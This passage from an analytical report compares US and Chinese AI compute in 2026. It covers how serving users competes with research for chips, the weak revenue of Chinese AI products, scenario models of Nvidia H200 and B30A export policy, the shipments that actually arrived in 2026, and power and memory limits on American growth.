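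Tencent's account supports the strongest objection to the idea that serving crowds out research. If a company serves users on chips that could not train a leading model, serving takes nothing from its large training runs. At least 40% of China's compute is probably of this kind, which in the invented example would be 0.8 million of its 2 million H100e. Serving could use all of those chips and leave free the 1.2 million that suit large training runs. China would still be far behind the United States in training compute, but because of its mix of chips rather than its users. Serving would take chips from large runs only if its load rose above 0.8 million H100e.

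Zhang reports that Zhipu's inference cluster has grown to 100,000 Chinese chips, and that all online traffic to its GLM-5.3-Flash model already runs on Chinese chips.

But these weaker chips could otherwise be used for research. One researcher in Li Zhaofeng's interviews chooses H20s for checking results, because such jobs would use only about 40% of a Blackwell's capacity. When H20s and similar chips serve users, developers have less compute for post-training and experiments. Serving therefore takes less compute from Chinese developers' pre-training than the simple formula implies, but close to the full amount from R&D that can run on any chip.

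### American companies are short of compute too

American developers showed many of the same signs in 2026. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use Claude at other times, according to Epoch AI. Moving requests out of peak hours raises serving utilisation, so Anthropic could serve the same number of tokens with fewer chips. Its service was still under strain. Its consumer site was available 98.92% of the time over 30 days in early 2026, or down for nearly eight hours, according to Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?*

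According to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, Amazon said that "capacity constraints" had limited its growth, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company was passing up opportunities for lack of compute. OpenAI also scrapped its video-generation model. Rationing and dropped products are weak evidence of a problem specific to China, since they also occur at companies with much more compute.

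American companies can respond to rising demand by getting more chips. Anthropic, for example, rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1. Chinese companies face the same rise but have far fewer ways to get leading chips, especially since November.

### Whether serving pays for more chips

Users can also help a developer's research by paying for it. The developer can spend the revenue from serving on chips, which may add more compute than serving uses. This has worked for Anthropic, whose spending on R&D compute has risen along with its revenue.

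Revenue from users funds less compute in China because Chinese users pay so little. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026. ByteDance's Doubao app had more than 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 and earned less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, mostly from commissions on shopping, 凤凰网 reports. One million yuan a day would rent about 3,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. OpenAI's 2025 revenue averaged $36 million a day, about 240 times as much, although that includes sales to businesses.

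Agents earn more. In the week before Tencent's November call, WorkBuddy brought in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, or about 1.4 cents per million tokens at its volume of 100 trillion tokens a day. If a chip processed tokens as fast as DeepSeek's did in early 2025, it would bring in about 24 cents an hour, far less than the $1.50 or more it costs to rent an H100. WorkBuddy was free to use until 15 November, so later income per token may be higher, but Tencent must share some of it with the developers of other models.

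Tencent's accounts nevertheless suggest that serving was not the main expense of its new AI products. They lowered operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to 卫夕指北, but gross profit by only about 2 billion. Gross profit counts the cost of serving but not of research, so most of the loss came from R&D, which includes high salaries as well as chips.

Large Chinese companies can also use income from other businesses to buy chips. ByteDance and Alibaba earn money from advertising and online shopping, and Tencent from games, so their chip budgets do not depend on what their chatbots earn. HK01 reports that the American research firm Rhodium Group doubts these subsidies can last if AI keeps earning too little. American developers do not cover their costs either. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that expenses were two to three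 times revenue at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Even a Chinese company with plenty of money gets less compute for it. By November a server with eight B300s cost more than 20 million yuan in China, five times the price at the start of the year, and buyers could not find a steady supply, according to Li Zhaofeng. That is about $150,000 per H100e, six times what the manufacturer charges for an H100. When prices rise, a start-up that rents its chips must also rent fewer of them or keep them for less time.

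Serving revenue may help model development more through Chinese chip makers. An analyst in the state newspaper Global Times argues that a larger inference market would give them the income and experience to develop better training chips (*Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, 2026). That would take years, and meanwhile the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many training chips they can make.

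## How the gap could change: scenario models of exports and production

The gap between American and Chinese compute depends on how many chips each country adds. China's additions depend partly on which American chips Washington lets companies export and which of those Beijing lets Chinese firms import. In late 2025, several analysts modelled how different export decisions would affect the gap in 2026, and events since then provide a check on their assumptions.

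### Yearly additions and total stock

Most of these models compare the compute that each country adds in a single year. The ratio of total stocks moves more slowly, because the chips that both countries already have still count. Take the invented stocks from the previous section, 15 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If the American stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, it gains 22.5 million, and:

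stock ratio after one year = (15 + 22.5) ÷ (2 + China's additions in millions)

| US additions for each unit China adds | China adds | Stock ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.7 million | 13.8 to 1 |
| 11.7 | 1.9 million | 9.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 5.6 million | 4.9 to 1 |

Even if the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China, the ratio of their stocks stays below 14 to 1 in the first year and reaches only about 21 to 1 after a second year on the same terms. The new stock ratio is an average of the old ratio and the ratio of additions, weighted by the shares of China's stock that are old and new. The more China adds relative to its existing stock, the faster the ratio moves. An export ban therefore widens the gap over several years, but large sales could narrow it within one.

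### Sales of a reduced Blackwell chip

In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip. It would reportedly have one processor die and four stacks of HBM, half as many of each as Nvidia's B300, and cost about half as much. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, because a developer can buy twice as many chips.

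IFP measured the effect on national totals in B300-equivalents. It assumed that American chip designers would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese ones 167,000. It also assumed that US customers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and partner countries the rest. With no exports and no smuggling:

US additions ÷ Chinese additions = (6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 = 31

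The other scenarios vary the share of American output that reaches China and whether manufacturers can make extra chips to meet Chinese demand. Unless they can, each chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for the United States and its partners. In the table, the number of chips for China is the assumed share multiplied by IFP's production figures.

| Scenario for 2026 | American chips that reach China, B300-equivalents | US advantage if output can expand | US advantage if it cannot |
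|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of American output smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American makers sell China 45% | 3.10 million | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 to 1 |

IFP's text gives 31% instead of 45% for the last row when output can expand, but the advantage of 1.6 follows only from 45%.

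In this model, smuggling 4% of American production cuts the US advantage by more than 60% because China's own output is so small. Smuggling is also one of the least certain inputs. IFP scaled up CNAS's 2024 estimate in line with production, which gives about 1 million H100e by IFP's conversion, twice Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

### Models of H200 sales

The administration turned down B30A sales in November 2025. On 8 December it announced it would approve sales of the H200, the best chip in Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. An H200 counts as one H100e.

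IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before, reran the model for the H200. An H200 cluster does about 70% as much training per dollar as a B300 cluster, so IFP assumed that the same Chinese budget would buy less compute. It also assumed that Chinese government subsidies would not exceed $15 billion and that buyers would keep smuggling Blackwells, which they would have no reason to do if they could buy the B30A legally.

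With no exports or smuggling, the US advantage in this version is 21 to 1 if developers calculate with 8-bit numbers and 49 to 1 with 4-bit numbers. A B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, but Hopper and Huawei chips cannot calculate in 4 bits. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce the advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 at 4 bits. IFP found no evidence that developers were yet training large models in 4 bits at scale, so the 8-bit figures were the better guide for training in 2026.

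*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that a single sale of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than its own factories could produce in any year until 2028 or 2029. To avoid exaggerating the effect, McGuire used a high forecast for Huawei of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. By the ratings used earlier for Huawei's chips, that is about 1.3 million and 2.0 million H100e, both well short of 3 million. Epoch AI's later estimate is even lower, at about 1 million H100e in 2028 from chips with Chinese HBM.

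Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast how much compute China would actually acquire. His central figure for 2026 was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The central figure is about as much as Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to hold. It rose to about 670,000 when he weighted the chips for inference. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of the total and Ascend chips made in China about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that Huawei got from foreign factories through intermediaries. The H200 share implies about 480,000 chips if one B300 equals 2.5 H200s, or about 730,000 at IFP's higher ratio, which uses the B300's 4-bit speed.

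### What reached China in 2026

The US government formally changed its policy in January 2026 to review H200 exports to China case by case. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If the limit applied to H200s alone, selling 3 million to China would have required selling at least 6 million in the United States, or 9 million in all. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million chips of all types in 2026, most of them more powerful than the H200, so McGuire's scenario was probably impossible under these terms.

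Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each firm's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

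The figures for Beijing's approvals and the Hong Kong stockpile come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources.

| Measure | H200s |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million |
| Implied by Grunewald's forecast | 480,000–730,000 |
| American licences, if all ten buyers could have 100,000 | up to 1 million |
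| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's total import approvals, as reported in July | possibly under 200,000 |
| Delivered to several large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

If all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips each, about 100,000 would have entered the mainland, plus small quantities through intermediaries. Nvidia's sales suggest a similar number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the average 2024 Hopper price of about $28,000, that is roughly 85,000 chips.

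The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $17 billion, seven times the quarter's reported sales. Nvidia told investors in August that its forecast for the quarter assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China. Nvidia may still have owned many of the chips or sold them to firms outside China, or the reported size of the stockpile may be too high.

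On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether shipments would resume.

The models' main error was in predicting how Beijing would act. McGuire called China's refusal to import the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived. IFP also noted that China had not restricted the H200 and expected companies to buy it in large numbers. But after Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing limited them. Grunewald also assumed that far more H200s would arrive than did, but he expected much less from Huawei than Epoch AI now estimates. These errors partly offset each other, so the 2026 total may still fall within his range.

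IFP's Chinese production figure was also low. It put Huawei's production at 111,000 B300-equivalents, or about 420,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e.

The ratio can be roughly updated for 2026 by starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100e for Nvidia. If Nvidia makes about 63% of American AI compute, as IFP assumed, the American total is 36.5 million H100e. A three-quarters share would give US customers about 27 million. China's smaller chip makers would add about 140,000 H100e to Huawei's 880,000 if the second half of the year matched the first.

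| China's additions in 2026 | H100e | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips and 100,000 H200s | 1.1 million | 24 to 1 |
| With smuggling at Epoch AI's 2025 level as well | 1.6 million | 17 to 1 |
| If Beijing also admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | 2.2 million | 12 to 1 |
| Chinese-made chips, the same smuggling and McGuire's 3 million H200s | 4.5 million | 6 to 1 |

The first two rows are closer to IFP's scenarios without exports than to any with exports. They leave out rented chips, which Chinese firms use but do not acquire. Smuggling may also have been lower in 2026 than in 2025.

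The third row shows how much now depends on a decision in Beijing. The chips in Hong Kong have more total compute than all the AI chips foreign companies had legally sold to China by the end of 2025, and they are much better for large training runs than the H20s, which make up half of that total.

The RTX PRO 5500, a weaker workstation card that complies with the export rules, could add some inference capacity in 2027. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia reportedly told its partners that they might receive only 5–10% of their orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. After a November summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump suggested that Blackwell sales to China might be possible in two or three years,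 according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### Whether sales add to China's total or replace Chinese chips

All of these models assume that an American chip sold to China adds to the country's compute. Supporters of exports argue that American chips would partly replace chips that Huawei or another Chinese company would otherwise have sold. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that keeping American chip makers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. On this view, American sales would take customers from Huawei and reduce the income it needs to develop better chips.

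IFP and McGuire reply that Huawei's output is limited by its supply of processors and memory, and that customers would buy more Ascends if it could make them. A company that cannot fill its orders does not produce less when it loses some of them to Nvidia. The long waits for Ascends and the price rises at Chinese chip makers in 2026 support their view, at least for now. A server with eight H200s also cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier.

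Replacement could cancel out only a small sale, such as the 100,000 or so chips that probably arrived. If 3 million H200s had arrived, China would still have gained more than 2 million H100e even if Huawei had stopped making AI chips altogether.

The argument is more plausible over the long term. If Chinese companies could buy H200s freely, they would have less reason to adapt their software to Ascends, and Huawei and the memory maker CXMT would have less reason to invest in more capacity. The effect on production might not appear until 2028 or later. IFP doubts that it would be large, because Beijing can guarantee demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules and import restrictions.

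Beijing's actions in 2026 are consistent with both views. Restricting imports to reduce dependence on American technology makes sense if officials believe that H200s would take sales from Chinese makers. But officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should use Chinese chips first for inference. If companies do this, the two kinds of chip hardly compete, and most of the H200s that Beijing allows in add to China's training compute.

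Legal sales can also replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented. A company that buys 10,000 H200s instead of renting 10,000 H100s abroad adds to the compute located in China but not to the compute Chinese firms can use. November's US rule on remote access made renting harder, so a larger share of any new sales would probably add to the compute Chinese firms can use.

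### Limits on the American side

The United States could also add less compute than the models project. In November 2025, power, financing, memory and manufacturing capacity constrained Nvidia's supply, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, a software vendor.

Power may limit how many of the chips can run. At the rate Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's GB200, about 830 watts per H100e, the 27 million H100e added by American companies would need roughly 23 gigawatts of new IT power in one year. China's additions of about 1 million Chinese-made H100e would need about 2 gigawatts, even at the much higher rate of Huawei's Horinger campus. If American companies could get only 15 of the 23 gigawatts on time, their 24 to 1 advantage in chips acquired would shrink to about 16 to 1 in chips running. The other chips would still count in sales data and could start later. Some of the American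 companies' chips will go to data centres abroad, where they depend on the local power supply.

A memory shortage affects production. Nvidia warned in 2026 that rising memory costs would reduce its profit margins, according to S&P Global (2026). Chips made for export use the same memory supply. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and a B300 eight, but the B300 provides 2.5 times as much compute. The memory used in H200s for China would therefore provide more compute if it went into B300s for American customers, though the B300's stacks are larger, so the difference is smaller than the number of stacks suggests. Manufacturing capacity is also scarce. Nvidia cannot promise to fill the Chinese orders for RTX PRO 5500s, partly because it plans to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of chips. Conditions in 2026 therefore look closer to IFP's scenarios in which output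 cannot expand than to those in which it can.

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal year 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, while the total compute of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Comparing the two growth rates suggests that each dollar buys about 20% more compute every year. If that continued, 70% revenue growth would roughly double the compute Nvidia sells, although its Rubin chips could improve compute per dollar faster.

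Even if American growth slowed, China's additions would have to grow faster to narrow the gap, but Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out. The H200s in Hong Kong would provide almost twice as much compute as the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with foreign memory in 2026.
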